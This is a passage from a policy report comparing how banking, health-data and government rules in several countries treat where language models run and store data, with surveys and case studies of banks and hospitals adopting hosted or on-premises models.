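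A critical provider from outside the EU must set up a European subsidiary within 12 months, or banks may no longer use it. Supervisors can question and fine the subsidiary, but the provider may keep its computers abroad. One authority leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, such as dropping a planned subcontractor outside the EU. It can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider consents and that country's authorities do not object.

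A provider that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can be fined up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day, for at most six months. The total is less than two days' turnover, or about half a percent of a year's. A provider can't be fined for rejecting a recommendation, but it has to explain why, and as a last resort a national supervisor can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. That would hurt the provider much more than the fine, and would also hurt any bank without a working exit plan.

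The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, published its own guide to cloud outsourcing in July 2025. The guide is not legally binding (ECB, 2025). The law firm CMS thinks it still adds work for these banks, because they have to show that their way of complying with DORA meets the ECB's expectations (CMS, *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*).

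The guide describes cloud services as cheaper, more scalable, more secure and more resilient than a bank's own infrastructure, but warns that a few providers dominate the market. Its good practices include listing the countries that the bank considers acceptable for its data, taking account of legal and political risks. *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025), by another law firm, Jones Day, advises banks to rehearse extreme failures of a cloud provider and have someone independent verify that their exit plans would work. If the ECB directly supervises the Portuguese bank, the bank should expect questions about whether it has switched the model off and kept operating.

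### Britain, the United States and Japan

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects firms to judge the risks of each data location, secure access and audit rights for important outsourcing, and plan for an exit. It doesn't require banks to keep their data in Britain. In April 2026 the Bank of England wrote that many of those who sent it feedback saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely, although some were concerned about the growing use of third-party models and data. Firms have an interest in keeping regulation light, but they would probably have complained if British rules forced them to buy their own hardware.

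Britain has also had a scheme for overseeing critical technology suppliers since January 2025. When Parliament's Treasury Committee reported on AI in finance a year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

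In 2023, the three main federal bank regulators in the United States issued joint guidance on outside suppliers. It covers each stage of a contract, from planning and initial checks to monitoring and termination, and calls for more care when the activity is critical. It mentions the risks of foreign suppliers and subcontractors but does not require banks to keep data in the United States. Regulators can also examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. An American bank that wanted to summarise complaints with a hosted model would mostly have to show that it had investigated the supplier and was monitoring it.

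Location matters a great deal under one American rule. Since April 2025, Justice Department regulations have restricted contracts that give companies linked to China, Russia and a few other countries access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. For financial data, "bulk" means records on more than 10,000 people. A bank that sent customer complaints to DeepSeek's hosted service in China could easily exceed that number, and would generally have to meet strict security requirements before sending them. If the bank downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran the model on a server in Ohio, no customer data would go to China.

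Japan's regulator also concentrates on who handles the data and why. *Financial AI in-house* (Yokota, 2026) summarises the Financial Services Agency's discussion paper on AI in finance, *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026). When a bank enters customer information into a generative AI service, it normally has to supervise the provider as a company entrusted with personal data, and the contract should address matters such as whether the provider may train on that data without instructions. The agency doesn't permit or forbid systems according to whether they run in the cloud or on local servers. Its discussion paper is meant to start a dialogue, so it doesn't prescribe the same measures for every bank.

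### India, South Korea and China

In April 2018, before the current language models existed, the Reserve Bank of India required companies to store payment data in India and gave them six months to comply. The rule covers the full details of a transaction, including customer and account information, although companies may also keep a copy of the foreign part of a cross-border payment abroad. A company that processes a domestic payment abroad must bring the data back to India and delete it from the foreign systems within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.

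This deadline is a problem for hosted models, because a complaint about a failed card payment may well include the transaction details that the rule protects. OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs for 30 days by default, so logs stored outside India can outlast the deadline by about four weeks. And if the Reserve Bank decided that summarising a complaint isn't payment processing, the permission to process abroad wouldn't cover it. The cautious solution is to keep inference, logs and stored data in an Indian cloud region, which doesn't require the bank to have its own hardware.

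The Reserve Bank enforced the rule in 2021, when it barred American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new customers in India because they had not complied. Mastercard waited about eleven months for permission to resume. The rule covers only payment data, so foreign banks may still keep other banking data abroad, such as a summary of a mortgage application.

South Korea requires banks to separate their internal networks from the internet, under Article 15 of its Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). If a bank's internal systems can reach a cloud server only over the internet, the rule blocks access whether the server is in Seoul or Virginia.

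In August 2024, the Financial Services Commission opened a way for firms to use generative AI despite the network separation rule. A firm can ask the Commission to designate a particular product as an "innovative financial service", which exempts it from the rule. Under the plan described in *Network separation rules for financial firms set for easing*, firms could also send out pseudonymised personal data, in which codes replace names and other identifiers, if the foreign operator accepted supervision by the Korean authorities. Pseudonymisation works better for tables than for complaint letters. A program can easily replace the name at the top of a letter, but the text below may still identify the writer by mentioning an employer, a village and a rare disease.

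The exemption used to be cumbersome because a firm had to repeat the designation process whenever it changed its model, and developers were releasing new versions every few months. Since April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated*, written confirmation has been enough for simple changes with a low security risk. The Financial Services Commission's separate exemption for administrative cloud software probably doesn't cover a tool that reads customers' complaints, so a bank would still have to apply for designation to use one.

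The Commission has quickly expanded its temporary exemptions for cyber defence. Digital Policy Alert dates the first announcement to 22 May and the second round to 3 September 2026. Financial News' *Active Response to Claude Mythos Threats"...FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) reports that the second round admitted small and midsize firms, which could not apply before. If the Commission carries out its December proposal to lift the separation rule for firms with advanced security, South Korea will be much closer to the European approach, at least for its best-defended banks.

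China has the broadest storage rules of the three countries. In 2011 its central bank told banks to store, process and analyse in China any personal financial information they collected there. Later laws require operators of "critical information infrastructure", a category likely to include the large banks, to store personal information and "important data" in China. These operators must also pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. In 2024 the authorities relaxed the rules for smaller transfers and for some transfers needed to fulfil a contract with the customer, such as a remittance abroad.

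Chinese law classifies financial account information as sensitive, and even a company outside critical infrastructure needs the security assessment if it sends sensitive information on more than 10,000 people abroad in a year. A mid-sized bank could exceed that number fairly quickly, so the threshold matters for a complaints desk. But the storage rules don't prevent the bank from using a cloud company with data centres in China. Foreign developers have also restricted access. OpenAI began blocking traffic from China to its API in 2024, and Anthropic has refused service to Chinese-controlled companies since 2025.

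| Country | Main rule | What must stay where | Is a regional cloud enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | DORA, plus the GDPR for personal data | Nothing has to stay in the EU under DORA, but the contract must name all locations | Yes, with the required contract terms and an exit plan |
| Britain | Supervisors' rules on outsourcing and third-party risk | No general location duty | Yes |
| United States | 2023 guidance on third-party risk, plus limits on bulk data going to certain countries | No general location duty | Yes, unless a company linked to a restricted country has access |
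| Japan | Data-protection law, with guidance from the Financial Services Agency | No general location duty | Yes, if the bank supervises the provider |
| India | 2018 rule on payment-system data | Payment data only in India, with an exception for cross-border payments | Yes, if inference, logs and storage are all in India |
| South Korea | Article 15 of the Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations | Internal systems apart from the internet | Only with an exemption |
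| China | Personal-information, data-security and cybersecurity laws, plus financial rules | For critical infrastructure, personal and important data in China | Usually, if the cloud is in China |

### What the surveys show

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of firms were already using AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The sample was 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood what they had deployed. The survey counted older techniques such as fraud scoring as AI. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, made up only 17% of the uses.

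A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022. This suggests that British firms were becoming more comfortable with third parties, but it doesn't measure how many language models ran on bank hardware. A bank may install a supplier's model on its own servers, or build its own application that sends every prompt to OpenAI. The survey is also two years old. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported that the next one was due in 2026.

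A 2026 Bank of Japan survey of 150 financial institutions provides newer figures, specifically on generative AI. According to Yokota, 79.3% (119 institutions) were using it and another 11.3% (17) were testing it. Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* reported that most considered the technology usable but wanted improvements. The institutions were more cautious about showing a model's answers directly to customers than about using it for drafting and transcription.

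An earlier survey by Japan's Financial Services Agency covered 130 firms, about 40% of them deposit-takers such as banks (*AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.0 版）*, 2025). About 70% of the firms broadly allowed ordinary employees to use generative AI. About half used general-purpose products unmodified, while others connected an outside vendor's model to their internal databases or trained it further. The agency attributes the high adoption to the ease of introducing a ready-trained model. Many of these firms were therefore probably using hosted services, since setting up a server is not easy, but the survey doesn't prove this.

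The only direct statement about infrastructure comes from a seller, NVIDIA, the main maker of AI processors. Its survey report *2026 年金融服务行业 AI 发展现状及趋势* (2026) found that 61% of respondents had used or evaluated generative AI in 2025. It concludes that financial firms are adopting open-source models and choosing a mix of their own and rented machines. Such a mix is plausible and fits the individual cases below, but NVIDIA profits from selling processors to both banks and cloud companies.

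### Why banks under the same law choose differently

The ECB directly supervises both BBVA of Spain and BNP Paribas of France, and both are subject to DORA, but they made nearly opposite choices. BBVA bought 3,000 licences for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's hosted product for companies, in May 2024 and later increased the number to 11,000. In December 2025, BBVA and OpenAI announced that they would extend access to all 120,000 of the bank's employees, across 25 countries. Most of this growth came after DORA took effect.

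BNP Paribas started working with Mistral in 2023 and signed a multi-year agreement in 2024. In 2025 it announced an internal platform that gives its businesses access to Mistral's models and to open-weight ones. The models run on dedicated processors in the group's own data centres. The bank presented the platform as a secure, shared service, so that each business wouldn't need to build its own.

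The same law applied to both banks, so it doesn't explain why they chose differently. BBVA seems to have wanted to give its staff a strong general assistant quickly, and accepted an outside host to do so. BNP Paribas appears to have been more cautious about data. Cost probably also played a part, since a group of its size already runs data centres and can spread the price of the processors over many uses. A small savings bank has the same legal options, but its expensive server would sit idle most of the night.

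In December 2025, HSBC announced a multi-year deal to self-host Mistral's commercial models, including future ones. Companies sometimes use "self-hosted" for software in their own rented cloud account, so the machines may not be in HSBC's buildings. Location law may have mattered indirectly, since HSBC operates in more than 50 countries and territories, including India and mainland China. A bank that can install a model itself can put a copy wherever the data has to stay, whereas with a hosted service it has to wait for the provider to open a region there. No single country's law would require self-hosting, but having to comply with many countries' laws makes it attractive.

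The largest American banks have mostly put their own software between employees and the models. EMARKETER reported that Goldman Sachs had launched an internal AI assistant across the bank and that JPMorgan had given most of the company access to its LLM Suite. Both banks have used these systems to offer models from outside developers such as OpenAI. The bank controls who logs in, what they may send and which model answers, but another company can still run the model. American banks have no location rule to satisfy, so they seem to have chosen this arrangement for the models' capability and built some safeguards into the software around them.

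In Japan, banks of different sizes have chosen different approaches for different jobs. Joyo Bank (2026), a regional bank, has been running a local model cut off from the internet since March 2026, and says this is to protect confidential and customer data. The Financial Services Agency doesn't require this, so the bank is being cautious. NTT Data Advanced Technology (2026), which hopes to sell such systems, tested a closed on-premises model for checking and modifying the design documents of financial software. Its stated aims are governance and predictable, fixed costs. Fixed costs make sense for a bank that expects heavy use, because hosted models usually charge by the amount of text, and a project that exchanges thousands of pages with the model can be expensive.

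Jiji Press' *Japan’s 3 Megabanks to Gain Access to OpenAI’s New AI Model* (2026) cites informed sources who expected the three largest Japanese banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, to get a new OpenAI model for cyber defence. It reports that the banks also wanted Anthropic's Mythos. They could not have downloaded either model, so for this task the banks put capability ahead of any preference for running models in-house.

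Chinese banks adopted local models faster than banks elsewhere. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks several Chinese banks announced that they had installed DeepSeek models on their own systems. They included the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the country's largest, and Postal Savings Bank of China. The Bank of Jiangsu, a regional lender, used one DeepSeek model to check contracts and a smaller one to help reconcile asset valuations.

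Law influenced banks' choices more in China than in Europe because it made sending customer files to a foreign host difficult, though the best-known foreign developers weren't selling in China anyway. Chinese law would have let the banks use DeepSeek through a domestic cloud company, but they ran it themselves, partly out of caution and partly because of timing and price. A capable model had become available for free, and the big state banks already had data centres and engineers to run it.

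## What health-data rules say about location, and what hospitals have done

Medical papers often claim that privacy law stops hospitals from sending patient data to a hosted model. Workum and colleagues write that the GDPR and HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, "mandate that patient information must not be disclosed to third parties", including companies that develop or host models. In the next paragraph, they advise hospitals to sign a strict contract with any outside host, which would be pointless if the law banned the disclosure. Nakamura and colleagues write more cautiously that sending patient data to publicly available cloud services may conflict with hospitals' security policies and violate HIPAA.

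These claims are true of consumer chatbots but not of hosted models in general. A doctor who pastes a patient's notes into a free ChatGPT account probably breaks the law in both Europe and the United States, because no suitable contract binds OpenAI to protect the notes. With such a contract, the doctor's hospital can lawfully send OpenAI the same notes. Whether the data may leave the country depends on other rules, which vary widely by jurisdiction.

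### HIPAA and the business associate agreement

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, and companies that handle identifiable patient information for them, which it calls business associates. A hospital may give patient information to a business associate once the two have signed a business associate agreement (BAA).

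In 2016, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, explained how the law applies to cloud companies. According to the law firm Hunton, a hospital's agreement with its host must state what the host may do with the data and require it to follow HIPAA's security standards. The host must report security incidents to the hospital, and any subcontractor that handles the data must accept the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the host must return or destroy the data if feasible. ClearDATA's *HHS Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, a summary by a company that sells cloud services to hospitals, adds that if that isn't feasible, the protections continue for any data the host keeps.

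HHS has punished a provider for skipping this step. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a provider that put data on more than 3,000 people on a cloud server without an agreement. That provider, Oregon Health & Science University, paid $2.7 million in 2016 to settle this and other security failings.

ZwillGen, another law firm, points out that a cloud company needs a BAA even if it can't view the data it stores. An American hospital that holds its own encryption keys therefore still has to sign one with its host.

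HIPAA gives a hospital weaker rights over its supplier than DORA gives a European bank. According to ZwillGen, HIPAA doesn't require the supplier to let the hospital audit it or to hand over security documents. A hospital that wants either has to negotiate for it, and a small hospital will probably fail.

HHS also allows hospitals to use a cloud company that stores patient data outside the United States, provided they have a BAA and follow the rest of HIPAA, which has no special requirements for data held abroad. Hospitals must still consider the location in their security risk analysis. HHS warns that the risk may be greater in, for example, a country with a documented rise in hacking, and that privacy protections may be harder for an American hospital to enforce overseas.

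A hospital can also take data outside HIPAA by de-identifying it. It can either remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and small geographic areas, or have an expert certify that the risk of recognising anyone is very small. De-identification works for many research datasets but not for a discharge letter, which needs the dates of admission and treatment.

### American limits on offshore data

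Some states have added the location rules that HIPAA lacks. Since July 2023, Florida has required providers that use certified electronic record systems to keep any patient information stored offsite, including by a cloud company, in the continental United States, its territories or Canada. Under a Texas law passed in 2025, healthcare organisations there have had to keep electronic health records in the United States or its territories since January 2026, so a hospital group that works in both states can no longer use a Canadian data centre.

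Both laws concern storage. If a model in Frankfurt processed a Florida patient's letter and the provider kept no copy, the hospital would probably comply with Florida's law, but it probably wouldn't if the provider logged the letter in Frankfurt for 30 days. In Texas it is less clear whether a log of prompts counts as a health record.

Public insurance programmes have their own rules. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover many older Americans, must report to the government within 30 days of signing a contract that lets a subcontractor abroad handle patient information. In Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, some states forbid offshore work in their contracts with insurers. A hospital may be bound by such a ban through its own contract with the insurer without noticing it.

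The Justice Department's limits on sending bulk data to companies linked to China and a few other countries also cover health data on more than 10,000 people. They apply even to de-identified records, so a hospital that shares such records may satisfy HIPAA and still break them. But a hospital can comply with all of these American limits by using a provider that keeps everything in the United States.

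### The GDPR and its national additions

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, puts health data in a special category and forbids anyone to process it unless an exception applies. This general ban may be the source of the belief that patient data can't leave the hospital, but the exceptions are broad. They include medical care by professionals bound by secrecy, explicit consent, public health and research.

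A hospital that may lawfully write a discharge letter may also hire a processor to help write it. The contract must limit the processor to the hospital's instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, control its use of subcontractors, give the hospital a right to audit, and require the processor to delete or return the data when the work ends. The GDPR's definition of a "third party" excludes processors, so a hospital that sends a letter to its processor isn't disclosing it to a third party in the sense Workum and colleagues suggest. The hospital will usually have to assess the risks to patients before it starts, and it needs a further legal basis if the data leaves the European Economic Area.

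The GDPR also lets each country add conditions for health data, and some have been strict. Bavaria's hospital law used to allow hospitals to send medical data only to other hospitals for processing, which ruled out commercial hosts. The state relaxed the rule in 2022.

In France, a company that stores patient data for a hospital must pass a security audit to get a certificate called HDS (*hébergeur de données de santé*, or health-data host). The government approved a stricter version in April 2024 that requires certified hosts to store the data in the European Economic Area. This version has applied to new certificates since November 2024 and to all hosts since 16 May 2026. Staff outside the area may still view the data remotely if the access meets the GDPR's transfer conditions, but the host must tell its customers about that access and about any foreign laws that could force it to disclose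 data.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have HDS certificates, so a French hospital can use a regional cloud. The hospital needs no certificate to store its own patients' data on its own servers. It is less clear whether a service that runs a model but stores nothing needs one, because lawmakers wrote the rule with storage in mind. A cautious hospital would probably ask for the certificate anyway, especially since many model services keep logs to check for misuse.

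### Germany's cloud rule

Germany's rule, section 393 of Book V of the Social Code, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It applies to cloud services in the statutory health system, which covers about 90% of the population, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. BDPK (2026), an association of private hospitals, sets out the current text beside the changes it would like. Hospitals, doctors and health insurers may process health and social data in a cloud service if they meet these conditions:

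- The processing takes place in Germany, elsewhere in the EU, in a country that German social law treats as equivalent (the rest of the European Economic Area and Switzerland), or in a country whose data protection the European Commission has formally accepted as adequate.
- The "data-processing body" has an establishment in Germany.
- That body has a current C5 report, in which an auditor checks a cloud service against security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.
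- The hospital carries out the security measures that the report leaves to customers, and takes other measures that match the current state of technology.

The German Hospital Federation notes that only "type 2" C5 reports have counted since 1 July 2025 (DKG, 2025). Auditors check the design of a provider's security for both types of report, but for type 2 they also test whether the measures worked over a period of months. The federation wanted a two-year transition to match the usual length of hospitals' contracts, and feared that the rule would otherwise create disputes over liability without improving security. The health ministry's *Verordnung über gleichwertige Sicherheitsnachweise zum C5-Standard für Cloud-Computing-Dienste im Gesundheitswesen* (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2025) lists other certificates that can replace a C5 report.

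A German hospital that picks a European region on Azure passes the location test in section 393, but one that picks a "Global" deployment fails if Microsoft may run the model in a country without an adequacy decision, such as India. The United States has had a partial adequacy decision since 2023, which covers companies that join a transatlantic privacy scheme. As long as that decision stands, section 393 allows some patient data to leave Europe.

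People disagree about how strictly to read the rule. According to BDPK, some think a cloud service breaks it if anyone in a country without an adequacy decision can reach the data, even in theory. On that reading, using a data centre in Frankfurt could be unlawful because one support engineer in India could reach the data. It is also unclear whether the "data-processing body" is the company that runs the machines or the software firm that rents them and sells a service to the hospital. Depending on the answer, a start-up that sells a tool for writing discharge letters may need its own C5 report.

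BDPK wants the term to mean the company that runs the machines. It would also accept an establishment anywhere in the EU and the GDPR's other transfer safeguards, such as standard contract terms. It argues that the current rule conflicts with EU law because the GDPR leaves countries little room to restrict transfers further. One critic in heise online's *Consultants* calls the German rule inapplicable for this reason, though he expects that any company that ignored it would end up before the European Court of Justice.

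The association has an interest in the outcome, since its members want to use cloud services and American models. So does the healthcare group Fresenius, which registered its own lobbying on section 393 in *Rechtssichere Cloud-Nutzung im Gesundheitswesen* (2026). BDPK hopes to change the text through a wider health-data bill. Parliament's news service outlined the bill on 1 October in *Umfassende Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen geplant* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026).

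German law defines a cloud service as on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A single server that a hospital runs for its own staff probably falls outside this definition. The hospital would then not need a C5 report, but would still have to meet the security rules for its other systems.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that will make it easier to share health records across borders for treatment and for purposes such as research. It entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from 26 March 2027. Most of the rules on research use, and those on exchanging patient summaries and prescriptions, apply from 26 March 2029. The exchange rules extend to discharge reports, laboratory results and medical images in March 2031.

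For treatment, the regulation doesn't make hospitals store records in the EU, but it allows member states to require this. France could therefore keep its storage rule. For research and other secondary uses, the public bodies that grant access to health data must store and process it in the EU, or in a country with an adequacy decision. Researchers will work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only results that identify nobody. A company that wanted to train a model on records from many hospitals would have to run its training software inside that environment. It would also have to show that the finished weights didn't contain anyone's records, which may be difficult because models can memorise parts of their training text.

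### China and the United Arab Emirates

Since 2014, China's health authorities have forbidden medical institutions to store population health information on servers abroad or to rent foreign servers for it. Further measures in 2018 required domestic storage of health "big data" and a security review before any of it leaves the country. Medical information also counts as sensitive under the general privacy law, so the 10,000-person threshold for a government assessment applies to hospitals as well as banks. The largest Chinese hospitals see 10,000 outpatients in a day. Under these rules, a hospital can still use a cloud company with servers in China.

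Under a 2019 law in the United Arab Emirates, a clinic in Dubai may not store, process or transfer health information abroad unless the health ministry has made an exception. A 2021 ministerial decision listed several exceptions, including some telemedicine and laboratory tests. Because the law covers processing as well as storage, a provider that stored the clinic's letters in Dubai but ran the model in Ireland could break the law even if it immediately deleted the Irish copy.

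| Rule | Where patient data may be stored | Whether a model elsewhere may read it | Applies since |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: HIPAA | Anywhere, with a BAA and a risk analysis | Yes, on the same terms | Cloud guidance from 2016 |
| Florida | Continental US, its territories or Canada | Probably, if no copy stays abroad | July 2023 |
| Texas | US or its territories | Probably, if no copy stays abroad | January 2026 |
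| EU: GDPR | European Economic Area, or elsewhere with a legal basis for the transfer | Yes, on the same terms | May 2018 |
| France: HDS certificate | European Economic Area | Only under the GDPR's transfer conditions | May 2026 for all hosts |
| Germany: section 393 | EU, equivalent countries, or countries with an adequacy decision | Only in those countries | July 2024, with type 2 reports since July 2025 |
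| China | Mainland China | Only if the transfer abroad is approved or exempt | 2014, with additions in 2018 and 2021 |
| United Arab Emirates | Inside the country, with exceptions | No, with exceptions | 2019 |

### Rules that hospitals and ethics boards set themselves

A hospital's security policy may prevent doctors from using a hosted model, even where the law allows it, by requiring patient data to stay on the internal network. The hospital can change such a policy at any time. Some policies instead restrict what staff can use a model for. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave its staff GPT-4 through a private Azure deployment that met HIPAA's requirements, but initially barred them from using it in direct patient care.

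Customers can also demand more than the law requires. BVMed, the German medical-technology association, gives the example of an insulin pump that sends readings through an app to a cloud platform. Section 393 covers the platform, but some health insurers demand C5 reports for the app and the transmitter too.

In research, an ethics board also approves how a study will handle data and may require identifiable records to stay on hospital servers. If patients signed a consent form that promised this, researchers must keep the records there, even if HIPAA or the GDPR might have allowed them to use an outside processor.

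Data-use contracts can have the same effect. MIMIC, a widely used collection of American intensive-care records, is de-identified, so HIPAA doesn't apply to it. But researchers who download it agree not to share it, and its distributor, PhysioNet, has told them that this rules out pasting records into ChatGPT. PhysioNet suggested certain cloud services with suitable privacy settings instead. A medical team that reports running a local model for privacy reasons may therefore be following a contract, a board's decision or a hospital policy, which readers can easily mistake for a legal ban.

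### Hosted models in American hospitals

American hospitals have been using hosted models under BAAs for several years. Epic, a leading supplier of hospital record systems, began adding OpenAI models on Azure to its software in 2023, so hospitals can use them without dealing with OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI (2026) named eight organisations that were already introducing it, including Boston Children's Hospital, the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre and HCA Healthcare, one of the largest American hospital companies. Hospitals can sign a BAA, choose where OpenAI stores their data and hold their own encryption keys. OpenAI promises not to train models on what they share.

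This announcement comes from the seller and doesn't state how many doctors use the product, but it shows that large hospitals with their own lawyers consider such an arrangement lawful.

The agreements cover only some of a product's functions. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* includes ordinary chat, voice and web search, and OpenAI keeps search queries in its own index so that they don't reach a company such as Microsoft. The document excludes "improved memory", which draws on a user's past conversations, and agents that browse the web from OpenAI's cloud. A hospital can switch on the excluded functions, but its staff must then keep patient information out of them.

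Anthropic's HIPAA contract covers chat and web search in its Enterprise product but not the connectors that link Claude to services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Besides buying the Enterprise plan, the hospital must activate a special HIPAA setting. Some excluded functions are available to staff by default, so the hospital also has to train employees not to use them.

Anthropic's help pages are inconsistent about whether its business associate agreement (BAA) covers Claude on Azure. One lists Claude in Microsoft Foundry as a covered service. Another, *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, states that the agreement doesn't apply to services bought through another company's cloud. A hospital planning to use Claude on Azure would need a clear answer in writing before sending any patient data.

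HIPAA doesn't require zero data retention either, although Workum and colleagues advise hospitals to insist on it. Anthropic's BAA lets hospitals use models such as Claude Fable 5 with patient data, even though these models require 30-day retention. A hospital's own no-retention policy may therefore prevent it from using the strongest models.

### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals began installing DeepSeek's models in early 2025, at about the same time as the banks. The best available count is from Zeng and colleagues, who reported in an April 2025 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* that more than 300 hospitals had adopted the models since January. According to an article in the *Journal of Medical Systems* that spring, 90 tertiary hospitals, the top tier of the Chinese system, had adopted them.

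These counts amount to less than 1% of China's approximately 38,000 hospitals and a little over 2% of its nearly 4,000 tertiary hospitals. They also appear to depend on announcements and press reports, so a trial in one department counts the same as a hospital-wide system. Hospitals had a reason to announce early because DeepSeek was getting enormous attention at the time. The number is probably much higher by now.

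The law gave these hospitals a reason to avoid foreign hosts but didn't require them to buy servers. Many Chinese hospitals already kept their record systems on internal networks without internet access, which made a downloaded model easier to connect than a hosted one. Suppliers also started selling servers with DeepSeek already installed, so hospitals without AI engineers could buy one much like any other equipment. The title of the JAMA commentary raised the possibility that hospitals had moved "too fast, too soon".

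### One German hospital's own system

The survey from the university hospital in Magdeburg includes an unusually detailed description of the on-premises system. The hospital's data team opened the platform to staff on 3 March 2025. According to Grünig and colleagues, the server had two AMD processors, 2,304 gigabytes of memory, 120 terabytes of storage and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of its own memory.

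The model was Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which has about 90 billion weights and can read images as well as text. At the usual two bytes per weight, it would need about 180 gigabytes, more than twice the H100's memory, so the hospital presumably ran a compressed version or kept part of the model in slower memory. It produced about 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so a one-page German letter would take roughly half a minute.

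Downloaded models still come with legal conditions. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 does not allow companies based in the EU to use them. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a public university hospital, but a private German clinic that copied the Magdeburg design would have to choose another model.

The hospital employed 5,511 people. The team considered 1,484 of them its target group, and 322 of those had registered. Two months after the launch, the team invited all 322 to answer ten questions, kept the survey open for 26 days and sent two reminders. It received 91 complete responses, a rate of 28%. Forty came from administrators, 27 from healthcare staff and 24 from researchers.

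About 63% of respondents used the platform at least once a week, and 44% estimated that it saved them at least half an hour of work per week. Most needed less than 15 minutes to learn it. Seventy percent were at least moderately satisfied with its speed and reliability, while somewhat fewer were satisfied with the quality of its answers.

People used it for different tasks depending on their job. Just over half of the administrators had it write letters and emails, compared with 6 of the 27 healthcare staff. Half of the researchers used it to revise scientific papers, and slightly more than half used it to translate. Healthcare staff were the main users of decision support. Much of this work, such as revising a paper, may involve no patient data, so using a hosted model for it would have raised few privacy questions.

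Besides false answers, respondents criticized how the platform handled uploaded data (seven people) and its performance (six). They asked for better support for PDF files, tools for making figures and videos, training courses and export to Excel. Some wanted the platform connected to the hospital's record system so that it could help with doctors' reports. Without that connection, staff had to move the text themselves, which is an obstacle to using the platform for discharge letters.

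The low response rate makes the share of weekly users uncertain. The 57 people who reported using the platform every week make up 18% of the 322 registered users, so the true share could be anywhere from 18%, if no one who didn't respond used it weekly, to 89%, if all of them did. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, as Grünig and colleagues acknowledge. The team also offered free research data storage to the three departments that returned the most questionnaires, which may have attracted people with little to say about the platform.

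The time savings are the users' own estimates, and the team didn't test whether the differences between professions were statistically significant because the groups were so small. The survey also missed the roughly 1,160 people in the target group who had never registered. Some of them may have preferred ChatGPT or not wanted a language model at all.

Grünig and colleagues reject ChatGPT and similar tools for hospital use on the grounds that these tools train on what users type. Many consumer accounts do allow this unless the user opts out, but OpenAI's healthcare contracts exclude it. The researchers suggest that secure virtual machines in a European cloud might protect data more cost-effectively than their own server, but explain that they also wanted a system on which scientists could analyse large amounts of patient data directly.

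## What government rules say about location, and what agencies have done

Unlike banks and hospitals, governments write the location rules for their own records. They usually start by sorting the records by how much harm a leak would do. Each class has conditions on where the computers may be, who else may use them and who may maintain them. An ordinary commercial cloud is usually acceptable for the lower classes. In the United States, only classified information has to stay on machines that are physically cut off from public networks, though a cloud company can own them.

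### The American ladder

A US civilian agency that wants to rent a cloud service normally needs one approved by the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. The government set it up in 2011 so that agencies wouldn't each have to inspect the same service from scratch. The agency rates its system by the worst harm that would result if the information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. Limited harm makes the system "Low", serious harm makes it "Moderate", and severe or catastrophic harm makes it "High". The standard security baselines contain 156 requirements for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High.

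FedRAMP's location rules depend on whether a system is rated Low, Moderate or High, based on the harm a security breach could cause. High systems have to stay in the United States or somewhere else under American jurisdiction. FedRAMP has no general location rule for Low and Moderate systems, though an agency can write one into its contract. A system that uses a model to sort letters from the public would probably be Low if the letters asked about opening hours, and usually Moderate if they were disability claims with medical histories attached. It would be High if the letters came from informants in criminal cases, because a leak could get someone killed.

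The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adds its own conditions. It has four impact levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because it merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4. Top Secret information has a separate approval process.

| Level | Typical information | Where the system may run | Examples of approved model services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity, such as a recruitment leaflet | Public cloud in the US | Generally those with FedRAMP Moderate or High |
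| 4 | Controlled but unclassified, such as a personnel file | US cloud with strong separation between customers, reached through the military's own network | OpenAI models on Azure, Gemini, Claude on AWS |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems | Infrastructure reserved for government customers | The same three |
| 6 | Secret | Dedicated machines in cleared facilities, on the Secret network | OpenAI models on Azure, air-gapped Gemini |
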